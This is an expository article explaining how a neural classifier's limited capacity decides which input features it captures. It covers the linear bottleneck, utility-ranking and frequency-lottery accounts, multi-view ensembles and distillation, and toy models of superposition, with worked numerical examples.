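# How limited capacity decides which features a trained classifier captures and what it computes

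## Features, capacity and the argument in outline

A neural network classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "dog", "cat" or "car" for a photograph, or "favourable" or "unfavourable" for a film review. Engineers choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts these numbers using labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. Gerstner (2019), in the EPFL lecture course *Artificial Neural Networks*, says that the output should also be correct for new images.

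Engineers also choose the size of the network before training, and a photograph may have many more properties that bear on its label than a network of that size has room for. According to one argument, training then keeps the properties that reduce the average error most and drops the rest, and the network predicts from the kept ones alone. Whether this is right depends heavily on what counts as a property, or *feature*, and what counts as room, or *capacity*. Researchers use both words in several senses.

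### The parts of a classifier

A network that sorts photographs into dogs, cats and cars receives each photograph as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. A layer is a group of units, called neurons, that all receive the same list of numbers. Each neuron multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2023) defines the whole network as the composition of its layers. The width of a layer is its number of neurons. For any one photograph, the outputs of a layer of width 100, called its activations, are the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space. The last layer turns its input into a probability for each category.

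The loss measures how bad those probabilities are. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) writes as −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label yᵢ of each example xᵢ, averaged over all N examples. A dog photograph to which the network gives "dog" with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.1 it adds 2.30. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and changes the weights slightly in that direction. A change that helps slightly on a thousand ordinary cars can lower the average loss, and so be favoured by training, even if it hurts on one odd cat.

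### What counts as a feature

In the example, fur, wheels, a long snout and the slit pupil of a cat are all features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, that neurons in real vision networks respond to curves, dogs' heads at a particular angle, cars and even particular famous people. Defining a feature is surprisingly hard, and the paper considers three possible definitions.

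Through most of their work, Elhage and colleagues take a feature to be a property of the input which a sufficiently large network "will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". Curve detectors qualify because they turn up repeatedly in good vision models. This definition is narrower than counting any function of the input as a feature, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", though it looks like a mixture of two. It also doesn't require that a human can understand the property. A network that predicts how proteins fold may pick up a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and it would be odd to deny that this is a feature. Elhage and colleagues concede that their definition is slightly circular and warn against settling on any definition too early.

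This definition is useful here because it refers to some other, larger network, so a feature can exist even if the network being studied lacks it. Many current definitions do not allow this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings), treats a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activations that corresponds to a human concept. By that definition, a feature that the network has failed to capture cannot exist. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is whatever carries the information inside the network, from the content, which is what the vehicle represents. In these terms, a missing feature is content for which the network has no vehicle. In what follows, a feature is therefore a property of the input that a model can detect and use,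 and a relevant feature is one that would improve the prediction if the model had it.

Another drawback of the large-network definition is that it excludes any useful property that training misses in networks of every size. No network has a neuron for such a property, so it doesn't count as a feature, and we can't describe missing it as a failure to capture a feature. The wider wording, "can detect and use", includes such properties.

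A second difficulty is that an argument about a network having more features than room for them requires counting features, and researchers disagree about what counts as one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to single neurons, to directions in activation space, to components of circuits, and to the elements learned by a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few items from a long dictionary). Sparse autoencoders do not settle how many features there are, because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, their features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. In toy models the experimenter puts the features in and knows their number, but for a real network, a count such as 10,000 captured features depends on both the network and the measuring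 method.

Most of the theory also assumes that a layer represents a feature as a direction in its activation space. If fur has direction w₁ and wheels have direction w₂, a photograph with fur of strength f₁ and wheels of strength f₂ produces the activation f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from feature strengths to activation is linear. Detecting fur from the pixels takes a very nonlinear computation.

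### Senses of capacity

Width is the sense of capacity closest to the picture of features as directions. A layer of width 100 has room for 100 directions at right angles to one another, and so for 100 features that don't interfere with each other. It may carry more if their directions overlap (superposition), so width alone does not determine how many features fit.

People usually describe a model's size by its parameter count, which can mislead. Chen and colleagues estimated "learning capacity", a measure of how many independent combinations of weights the data determine. They calculate it from the rate at which test loss falls as the training set grows. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on images of handwritten digits, had 78,902 weights and an estimated learning capacity of 609, or 0.8 per cent of the weight count. The uncertainty (±560) is nearly as large as the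 estimate, but the other image classifiers they measured also stayed below 2 per cent. One therefore cannot infer the number of captured features from the parameter count, though these results do not show that the remaining 98 per cent of the weights are free to capture more.

Capacity in bits measures how much information a layer can carry, and it depends on the precision of the activations as well as the width of the layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that separates seven quantities all discussed as capacity, gives a bound of m·log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits for a layer of width m, where each activation lies between −R and R and δ is the smallest difference that still counts. For example, two neurons with values between −1 and 1 and a resolution of 0.01 can carry at most about 15 bits. The bound grows without limit as δ shrinks towards zero,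 so a finite width doesn't limit capacity in bits unless the precision or noise level of the activations is also specified.

*The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) defines an architecture's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of input-output functions it can express across all settings of its weights. A single neuron with a hard threshold and two binary inputs can express 14 of the 16 possible functions, so its capacity is about 3.8 bits. It cannot express "exactly one input is on" or its opposite. A network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, but *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the required size may grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

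Training may not find a setting of the weights that would work, even if one exists. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) call the full set of functions a network can express its representational capacity. Its effective capacity is the smaller set that a particular training procedure can reach on at least one dataset. Effective capacity is still broader than what matters for a given classifier, which has only its own dataset to learn from. Arpit and colleagues conclude that a measure of capacity that ignores the data is unlikely to explain how well networks perform on new examples.

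### The argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The domain contains more relevant features than the network has room for.
2. Relevant features differ in utility, that is, in how far the average loss falls when the network captures them.
3. Training changes the weights so as to lower the average loss.
4. Therefore training fills the room with the features of highest utility and leaves out the rest.
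5. Therefore the output for any input is the best guess at the label that the kept features allow.

A feature's utility is the fraction of inputs in which it appears multiplied by the average amount it lowers the loss on those inputs. Suppose that a long snout is visible in 40 per cent of the photographs and lowers the loss on those by 0.5 on average, while a slit pupil is visible in 1 per cent and lowers the loss on those by 0.6. The slit pupil helps more when it is visible, but its utility is only 0.006, against 0.2 for the snout, so a network with room for one more feature keeps the snout. Given a close-up of a cat's eye with no snout in the frame, that network can only output the probabilities that fit photographs with fur and no visible snout in general, perhaps 60 per cent cat and 40 per cent dog.

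Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument, also in numbered form, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that many prediction problems break down into a countable set of "quanta", pieces of knowledge or skill that a model has either learned or not. Optimally trained networks should first learn the quanta that reduce the loss most, and larger networks should learn more of them. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) prove the selection step in a fully linear setting, where the best layer of width N keeps the N features with the largest product of frequency and variance.

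Whether a network is short of room for features is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the task. Michaud and colleagues make a shortage plausible for text. Predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists takes a good deal of physics, continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic, and the internet contains a great many such cases. A shortage looks much less likely for a large network trained on a modest collection of photographs. As Arpit and colleagues stress, networks of ordinary size can fit training sets whose labels are pure noise, and a network that can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels would seem to have room for a feature such as slit pupils. This objection is serious but not decisive, because a memorised label is not a feature, so room for memorised labels is at best indirect evidence of room for features. When Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization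 in image classification*, trained networks from different starting weights on the same random labels, the networks gave different predictions for new images, whereas networks that learn real patterns tend to give the same ones.

The argument relies on a fixed ranking of features from most to least useful. This is a simplification, because a feature's usefulness can depend on which others the network already detects. For example, detecting the pupil may add a lot to a network that doesn't detect the shape of the ears, and almost nothing to one that does. Michaud and colleagues looked at how the loss on individual words changed across language models of increasing size and found that for most words it improved at several sizes rather than at one. They take this as a sign that most predictions draw on several quanta at once.

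The weakest step in the argument is from premise 3 to the selection in 4. Training lowers the average loss, but for the conclusion to follow, the loss must come close to the lowest that a network of this size could have. Michaud and colleagues make this condition explicit by referring to "optimally trained" networks. Statement 5 also requires that the layers after the bottleneck be able to compute the best guess from what reaches them.

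### Three reasons for a missing feature

Suppose someone inspects the finished classifier and finds no trace of the slit pupil. The network may lack the capacity for it, in the strict sense that no setting of the weights would capture the pupil together with all the more useful features. Adding the pupil would then mean giving up something more useful. A network can lack capacity in this sense even if it could capture the pupil alone. Huang and colleagues designed their experiments so that every network could learn each task on its own, yet the narrow networks still failed on the rare tasks in the mixture. Training them up to ten times longer did not help.

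It may also be that suitable weights exist but training fails to find or keep them. For example, each close-up of a cat's eye shifts the weights a little towards detecting pupils, but hundreds of ordinary photographs shift them back before the next close-up. A bias in training towards simple patterns can have a similar result.

A classifier may also fail to capture a feature because the training data do not show it. If every cat in the training set has its back to the camera, no network, however large, will learn from those photographs that the pupil matters.

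Statisticians have long divided error in much the same way. Kakade's lecture slides, *Optimization for Big data*, list approximation error (the set of available functions does not contain the right one), estimation error (the number of samples is limited) and optimisation error (finding the exact minimum takes too much computation). Optimisation error was a later addition, and Bottou and Bousquet showed in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that it changes the trade-offs for large problems.

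The model of Michaud and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the difference. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the parameters doubles the number of quanta that fit. If a network instead needs a minimum number of examples of each quantum, doubling the data helps less, because the quanta still missing are rarer than those already learned. In their toy experiment, the frequency of a quantum is inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.4. At that rate, doubling the data multiplies the number of quanta learned by about 1.6. They derive the same factor for doubling the training steps in a single pass through the data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model can accurately predict how the loss falls with parameter count but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training.

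In practice the causes are hard to tell apart. If the network captures the missing feature after training on new photographs, the data were at fault. If a wider network captures it, the original may still have been large enough. Huang and colleagues find that in wider networks the updates from common examples also do less to undo what the network learned from rare ones, so extra width can fix a failure of training as well as a lack of capacity. A strict capacity limit is ruled out if some setting of the original network's weights captures the pupil along with everything else. Proving such a limit means showing that no such setting exists, which is feasible in a linear toy model but very hard in a network of practical size.

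## Which features are kept when there is not room for all

Researchers have described the selection of features as either a ranking or a lottery. In a ranking, the network keeps the most useful features, so any two networks of the same width trained on the same data end up with the same ones. This has been proved, but only for very simple networks. In a lottery, common features are more likely to be kept than rare ones, but two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can end up with different sets. This is an assumption, though measurements on image classifiers of practical size suggest it.

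### The linear bottleneck

The simplest case is a network without nonlinear functions. It has n inputs, n outputs and a hidden layer of p neurons, with p smaller than n. The hidden layer is a bottleneck, meaning it has fewer dimensions than there are features to pass through it. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, worked out exactly what such a network computes when training minimises the squared error, which is the squared distance between output and target, summed over all examples.

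Suppose first that the network has to reproduce each photograph after compressing it to p numbers. The best network projects the photographs onto their first p principal components. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. This network's error is the total variation along the components it drops.

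When the targets are labels, the best network computes the predictions that a linear regression without a bottleneck would make, then projects them onto their first p principal components. Which features it keeps therefore depends on variation in the predicted outputs rather than in the inputs. Overall brightness, for example, varies a great deal between photographs, so it is needed to reproduce them, but it is useful for predicting labels only if it helps to tell dogs from cars.

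Baldi and Hornik also showed that the error has only one minimum, apart from changes of weights that leave the output the same. Every other selection of p components is a saddle point, where the slope of the error is zero but some small change of the weights lowers it. With ten components and three hidden neurons, 119 of the 120 possible selections are saddle points. A linear network with the wrong components is therefore never stuck in a local minimum. It may still improve slowly, because saddle points with lower error have fewer directions in which the error decreases, as Baldi notes in a companion paper.

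The kept components need not match individual neurons. Any invertible mixing of the hidden neurons leaves the output unchanged if the output weights undo it, and Baldi and Hornik expect training to arrive at a mixture that looks random. Someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would see the computation spread evenly among them and could easily miss that the layer as a whole carries exactly p components.

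### Ranking by utility

Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to a mixture of common and rare tasks. Each task is a regression, so the network predicts numbers instead of categories. Task k makes up a fraction πₖ of the examples. Its target depends on several features, which are mutually perpendicular directions in the input space, and feature j contributes λₖⱼ to the target's variance. All tasks share one linear encoder of width N, which projects the input onto N dimensions. Each task has its own linear decoder, which computes the prediction from this projection.

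The proof that the encoder keeps the N most useful features has three steps.

1. For a given encoder, ordinary least squares gives the best decoders. The error that remains on task k is Σⱼ λₖⱼ(1 − sₖⱼ), where sₖⱼ is the share of the feature's direction that lies within the encoder's N dimensions, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).
2. Multiplying each task's error by its frequency and adding up gives the total loss, Σ πₖλₖⱼ − Σ πₖλₖⱼsₖⱼ. The encoder has no effect on the first sum, so the best encoder is the one that makes the second sum as large as possible.
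3. The directions are at right angles, so their shares cannot add up to more than N. The second sum is therefore largest when the N features with the largest πₖλₖⱼ have a share of 1 and all others have a share of 0. (Huang and colleagues use a more general result here, Ky Fan's maximum principle.)

A feature's utility is its frequency times its variance, πₖλₖⱼ. Unless two utilities are exactly equal, this encoder keeps each feature completely or not at all. Nonlinear networks can also use superposition.

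In one example, a common task has frequency 0.92 and a rare one has frequency 0.08. Each has four features, with variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16.

| Variance of the feature | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| 1/4 | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| 1/9 | 0.102 | 0.009 |
| 1/16 | 0.058 | 0.005 |

A network of width 3 keeps the features with utilities 0.920, 0.230 and 0.102, all from the common task. It leaves 4 per cent of the variance unexplained in the common task and 100 per cent in the rare task, where it can do no better than predict the average. A fourth neuron captures the rare task's main feature (utility 0.080) and reduces that task's unexplained variance to 30 per cent. A fifth captures the last common feature, and only neurons added after that capture the other three rare features.

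Which features are kept depends on the data as much as on the width. At width 3, the main feature of the rare task displaces the third feature of the common task once the rare task makes up more than a tenth of the examples, since 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × 1/9. Raising the rare task's share from 8 to 11 per cent would therefore get its main feature captured, as adding a neuron would, but the classifier would lose the common task's third feature.

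The example also shows how a linear network corrects a wrong selection. Suppose a network of width 3 has the two best common features and the main rare feature instead of the third common one. Huang and colleagues calculate what happens if the network turns one of its directions by an angle θ from a feature it has towards one it lacks. The loss changes by (u − v) sin²θ, where u is the utility of the feature it has and v is the utility of the feature it lacks. Here that is (0.080 − 0.102) sin²θ, which is negative, so training can lower the loss by turning from the rare feature towards the third common one. If the network already has the three best features, every such turn raises the loss.

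To check the theorem, Huang and colleagues trained linear networks of many widths on mixtures of 32 tasks. Within each task the variances fell off as in the example (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), and the task frequencies fell off as a power of their rank. In one mixture the rarest task made up 0.25 per cent of the examples. They drew new examples at every step, so the networks never ran out of data. The loss on each task was close to the prediction at each width.

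In a sharper version of the experiment, every task had a single feature of variance 1, so utility depended only on frequency. A network of width N should then capture exactly the N most common tasks. This held across 17 widths from 1 to 64, apart from small deviations where the critical width lay between two of the widths tested.

A third version gave the rarer tasks more complex targets. Two features covered 90 per cent of the variance in the simplest task, while the most complex task needed twelve. Frequency alone now predicted the wrong order of features. The third feature of the rarest task was captured before some minor features of more common tasks, because variance fell steeply from one feature to the next in those tasks. The product of frequency and variance still predicted the losses well.

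These experiments are good evidence that training actually finds the best selection in this kind of network. How far the result carries over to a photograph classifier is much less clear, for three reasons. The encoder is linear, and a detector of fur cannot be. The decoder also receives the identity of the task with every example, while for a classifier it is a large part of the job to work out whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle. (Huang and colleagues find a similar order of learning in language models, but those experiments bear mainly on failures of training.)

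The third reason is that the theorem assumes features at right angles, which for these inputs means uncorrelated ones. Fur and long snouts tend to occur together. If two features have the same utility u and a correlation of 0.8, the principal components are their sum, with utility 1.8u, and their difference, with utility 0.2u. A network with one free dimension keeps the sum, which captures 90 per cent of the variance of each feature. The difference, which would distinguish furry animals with long snouts from those without, may rank below dozens of unrelated features. The network is then ranking blends of features, so it is hard to say whether it has kept the snout feature.

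### A lottery weighted by frequency

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, began by measuring real networks. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on random subsets of 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and cars. On average, the copies classified 84.5 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

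To compare features across copies of the network, Jiang and colleagues computed the first 50 principal components of each copy's activations in the last layer before the output, which were enough to preserve its accuracy. Each component counted as one feature. Two components from different copies counted as the same feature if their values across the test photographs correlated strongly, and a photograph contained a feature if the component's value on it was above a set threshold. The 1,000 components (50 from each of 20 copies) formed 680 groups. There would have been 50 groups if all the copies had learned the same features, and 1,000 if they had learned none in common.

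The figure of 680 suggests a lot of variety between runs, but it depends on how strong a correlation has to be to count. It also doesn't measure capacity, because the method assigns exactly 50 features to every network. The features are not the kind that people would name. Jiang and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in photographs that shared a single feature, though photographs that shared many features did look alike.

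They report four observations. The first is that feature frequencies have a long tail, with a few features appearing in very many photographs and many appearing in rather few. Training shortens this tail. Untrained networks have many more rare features than trained ones, and most of the drop happens in the first pass through the data.

More surprisingly, the photographs on which the 20 networks as a group were most confident contained fewer features than the others. They tended to be standard views, such as a car from the side, while the photographs with the most features showed unusual specimens or odd angles. The features in the difficult photographs were also rarer.

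The third observation, that more of the 20 networks had learned the features found in more photographs, bears most directly on selection. The relation was about linear or somewhat steeper. Part of this correlation may come from how the photographs were counted. A photograph counts as containing a feature if the component of any network in the group passes the threshold on it, so a feature that more networks share has more chances to be counted. This effect is limited because the components in a group are strongly correlated, but it probably makes the relation look tighter than it is.

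Pairs of networks that shared more features generally made more of the same mistakes. Pairs that shared few features varied widely in how many mistakes they had in common, and some had many. Jiang and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they compared more than 20 architectures.

They used these observations to build a simple model of a two-class task. A fraction p_d of the examples are dominant, and each contains n_d of the t_d common features of its class. The remaining fraction p_r are rare examples, each with n_r rare features out of t_r. A network has room for c features in total. It draws common and rare features at random, in proportion to p_d and p_r. This gives it c_d = ½p_d·c common features and c_r = ½p_r·c rare ones for each class. If the network has at least one of the features in an example, it classifies the example correctly. Otherwise it guesses and is right half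 the time.

The expected accuracy follows by counting. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. A dominant example contains none of the network's features with probability C(t_d − c_d, n_d) / C(t_d, n_d), and the same holds for rare examples with the other letters. Half of these examples are errors, so

accuracy = p_d · [1 − ½ · C(t_d − c_d, n_d) / C(t_d, n_d)] + p_r · [1 − ½ · C(t_r − c_r, n_r) / C(t_r, n_r)].

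Jiang and colleagues use the default values p_d = 0.7, t_d = 20, t_r = 180, n_d = 5, n_r = 10 and c = 20, which give the network 7 common and 3 rare features per class. The network misses every feature of a dominant example with probability of about 0.083, and every feature of a rare example with probability 0.842. Its accuracy is 0.958 on dominant examples, 0.579 on rare ones and 0.845 overall. Doubling c to 40 raises the overall accuracy to 0.894, with 0.9998 on dominant examples but only 0.647 on rare ones.

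The formula also gives the accuracy of a network that always takes the most frequent features first. Such a network would take common features before rare ones, because a given common feature appears in 17.5 per cent of the examples of its class and a given rare feature in 1.7 per cent. With room for 20 features, its accuracy would be 0.844, practically the same as with the lottery. With room for 40, it would take all 20 common features of each class and no rare ones, so its accuracy would be only 0.850, against 0.894 with the lottery. The best possible choice of 40, with 9 common and 11 rare features per class, gives 0.911.

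Ranking features strictly by frequency works badly here because the common features duplicate one another. A dominant example contains five of them, and one is enough for the network to recognise it, so with nine common features per class the network already recognises 97 per cent of the dominant examples. A tenth common feature would help slightly less than one more rare feature. But in the theorem of Huang and colleagues, the amount by which a feature lowers the loss does not depend on which other features the network has. Whether a fixed ranking exists therefore depends on whether features add to or replace one another, and in photographs they very often replace one another.

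Duplication also makes limited capacity less harmful. The two classes in this model have 400 features between them. By the same formula, a network with half of the common and half of the rare features would lack 200 relevant features but reach an accuracy of 0.994.

### Several features for the same class

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give another reason why networks might end up with different features. A photograph of a car usually shows headlights, wheels and windows, and any one of them is enough to recognise the car. They call such data multi-view. Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each. In each class, 80 per cent of the examples show both features, 10 per cent show only the first and 10 per cent show only the second. Every example also contains a faint trace of a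 feature from the other class, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

When a network trains on such data, its random starting weights favour one of the two features of each class, and it soon learns that feature. It then classifies 90 per cent of the training examples correctly, and once it does so with a wide margin, these examples hardly change the weights any more. The other 10 per cent are too few for the network to learn the second feature from, so it memorises them by their noise. The finished network classifies all of its training examples correctly but only 90 per cent of new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks with many classes.

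In this account, the network lacks the second feature even though it has room for it. Allen-Zhu and Li support this with experiments on ensembles, which average the outputs of separately trained networks. If each network picks up a given feature with probability one half, the chance that all ten networks in an ensemble miss it is 1 in 1,024, so the ensemble has nearly every feature. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, single networks of a fairly narrow type (ResNet-28-2) reached 76.4 per cent accuracy, and an ensemble of ten reached 81.1 per cent.

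Size alone does not explain the gain. When Allen-Zhu and Li joined ten such networks into one and trained them together, the accuracy was 73.2 per cent, lower than that of a single network. Width also made little difference to how much an ensemble helped. For a version five times as wide, an ensemble raised the accuracy from 81.5 to 84.7 per cent, removing 17 per cent of the errors, compared with 20 per cent for the narrow version. If the single networks lacked features mainly because they were narrow, we would expect ensembles to help the wide ones much less.

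The strongest evidence comes from distillation, in which a new network learns to match the averaged outputs of an ensemble instead of the true labels. A network of the same narrow type trained this way reached 79.0 per cent accuracy, which preserved more than half of the ensemble's gain. According to the multi-view account, this works because the averaged outputs are graded, for example 90 per cent cat and 10 per cent car. The 10 per cent comes from a faint car feature that some ensemble members have learned. To reproduce it, the new network has to learn that feature too, even if it could already classify every training photograph without it. The features that the single networks lacked therefore seem to fit, at least in large part, into a network of the same size.

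A single earlier network can also serve as the teacher. This is called self-distillation, and it raised the accuracy of the narrow type from 76.4 to 78.1 per cent. The explanation is that the new network learns one feature because of its own starting weights and another from its teacher. A single network misses a given feature half the time, while two networks with independent starting weights both miss it a quarter of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem therefore puts the error after self-distillation at no more than about half that of a single network.

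In all of this work the features are inferred from accuracy, which matching graded outputs might improve for other reasons. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) treats the multi-view account as a hypothesis. The claim that photographs contain duplicate features has more direct support. Allen-Zhu and Li took an intermediate layer of a trained network, discarded seven eighths of its channels (the separate feature maps the layer produces) and trained new networks on what remained. In one case the accuracy of single networks fell only from 79.1 to 76.9 per cent, and that of the ensemble from 82.6 to 82.2 per cent. Heat maps also showed that ten networks relied on different parts of the same car.

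Jiang and colleagues found that the easy photographs in CIFAR-10 have fewer features than the hard ones. This contradicts the multi-view model, in which easy examples have all the features of their class, so every network recognises them whichever feature it has learned. Jiang and colleagues therefore separated dominant examples, which have a few common features, from rare examples, which have many rare ones. The multi-view model also gives both features of a class the same chance of being learned, whereas in CIFAR-10 some features turn up in many more networks than others.

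The two studies contradict each other less than it may seem, because they mean different things by a feature. For Allen-Zhu and Li, a feature belongs to a class and is evidence for it, as wheels are for cars. Jiang and colleagues use principal components, which mostly appear in several classes, and a high value may count for or against the right class. A photograph of a car from an odd angle could contain many components and still show only one clear sign that it is a car. The measurements rule out the multi-view model as a description of principal components, but it is still an open question whether they rule it out for features like headlights and wheels.

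### Whether separate runs keep the same features

The ranking and the lottery lead to the most clearly different predictions for two networks of the same width, trained on the same data from different starting weights. Under the ranking, both networks keep the same features if training always reaches the minimum and no two utilities are equal. Their outputs are then the same, so averaging them gains nothing. Under the lottery, the overlap can be small. With the default values of Jiang and colleagues, two networks with 20 features each share about 5 on average, and two with room for 40 each share about 20. In the multi-view model with two features per class, two networks pick the same feature for about half of the classes.

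Real image classifiers fit the lottery better. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks with an average accuracy of 81 per cent agreed with each other on only 85 per cent of the photographs. Networks that had identical features and made the best possible use of them would agree on every photograph. Ensembles are further evidence, since they would hardly help if every member had the same features and used them equally well.

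Neither finding is conclusive, because two networks could have the same features but weigh them differently, and averaging would smooth out those differences too. Allen-Zhu and Li reject this explanation, partly because the accuracy of their CIFAR-100 networks varied by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points between runs. That argument is weak, since two equally accurate networks can misclassify different photographs. Their experiments with artificial data are more convincing, because on inputs drawn from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, accuracy varied more between runs than it did on photographs, yet ensembles did not help. Random differences between networks are evidently not enough to make an ensemble more accurate, so something about photographs must make the differences useful.

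Jiang and colleagues also tested two new predictions of their model. Merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into broader ones should not change the gap between accuracy and agreement, but training on photographs sorted by how blue they are could change it. The gap stayed at 4 to 5 percentage points after merging and ranged from 5 to 10 points in the five colour groups. These results match the predictions, but they are weak evidence because the agreement rate for the ordinary ten classes had a standard deviation of 7 points, more than the difference between any two of the gaps.

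The ranking and the lottery may well both apply, but to different features. Jiang and colleagues report that the networks trained on 45,000 photographs learned nearly the same top features and differed mostly in the rare ones. This is roughly what one would expect if utility decides which features are learned when the differences in utility are large, and chance decides when they are small. Even in the linear theorem, chance can decide between two features with exactly the same utility when only one fits, because either choice gives the same loss. In the multi-view model, the two features of a class have the same utility at the start of training.

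The accounts also rest on different assumptions. Huang and colleagues prove the ranking only for linear encoders and uncorrelated features, and nobody has proved it for an ordinary nonlinear classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training picks one of several duplicate features at random if the data has a certain structure. They argue, but do not prove, that real photographs have this structure. Jiang and colleagues assume their lottery rather than deriving it from training. They assume that a network draws features in proportion to their frequency, that one feature is enough for a correct answer, and that the network has a fixed number of places, c, to fill. The number c is not the width of any layer, and their experiments do not measure it.

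## Packing more features than dimensions

The ranking and the lottery both assume a given number of places for features. In a linear network, that number is the width of the layer, because the network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. A nonlinear network can benefit from doing so, and when it does, its width no longer determines how many features it captures. The limit then depends mostly on how many features are present in a single input.

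### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a layer has a single neuron and photographs have two features, fur and wheels. The network can store them in opposite directions, so that the neuron's value is the strength of the fur minus the strength of the wheels. For a photograph with fur of strength 0.8 and no wheels, the value is 0.8. The next layer reads off the fur by applying the ReLU to this value, which leaves it at 0.8. It reads off the wheels by reversing the sign first, and the ReLU then turns −0.8 into zero. Both readings are correct, but without the ReLU the reading for wheels would be −0.8.

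The scheme fails when both features are present. A dog beside a car, with fur at 0.8 and wheels at 0.5, gives a value of 0.3. The network then outputs 0.3 for fur and 0 for wheels, so both are 0.5 too low. This error is called interference, and in this scheme it always equals the strength of the weaker feature.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the two features occur together. Suppose each is present in a fraction p of the photographs, independently of the other, with a strength distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. A network that stores only the fur can at best output the average strength of the wheels, which leaves a mean squared error of p/3 − p²/4. A network that stores both in opposite directions has a total error of p²/3 for the two features. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.031 if the network drops the wheels and 0.003 if the features share. Sharing gives the lower error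 whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

Rarity helps because the loss from dropping a feature falls in proportion to p, while the loss from sharing dimensions falls in proportion to p². It doesn't help a linear network because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a well-trained one reaches the same solution however sparse the features are.

### The toy model and its three outcomes

To find out when training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built a model in which they knew every feature in advance.

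1. The input x is a list of n numbers, each the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.
2. The network compresses the input to m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the layer stores feature i.
3. The network reconstructs the input from these numbers as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). It reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it, and then adds an adjustable constant, the bias.
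4. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs. The experimenter sets the importance Iᵢ, which determines how much an error on feature i counts.

After training, the length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the layer represents feature i and close to 0 if it doesn't.

Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions to represent them in. How many it represented depended on the features' sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and ignored the other three, as a linear network would. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions and left out the fifth. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

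In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a positive reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The ReLU doesn't remove these readings, but a negative bias does, by pushing small positive readings below zero. The network then lengthens the directions slightly to make up for what the bias subtracts from real signals. This filtering works best when only one feature is present. At 90 per cent sparsity, 59 per cent of inputs contain none of the five features, 33 per cent contain exactly one and 8 per cent contain two or more, so most inputs with any feature have only one.

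In this model, the network can therefore ignore a feature, give it its own dimension, or make it share one with other features. Elhage and colleagues mapped where each outcome occurs by training networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature relative to the first. They compared the results with the calculated loss of each arrangement.

The error formulas above give approximate boundaries. If each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs, sharing the dimension beats dropping the second feature once the second is about 6 per cent as important as the first. If each is present in half of the inputs, the second has to be at least two thirds as important. Below the threshold, the network represents only the first feature, and if the second is far more important than the first, it represents only the second. The change from one arrangement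 to another is abrupt because each has its own loss curve, and the arrangement with the lowest loss changes where the curves cross.

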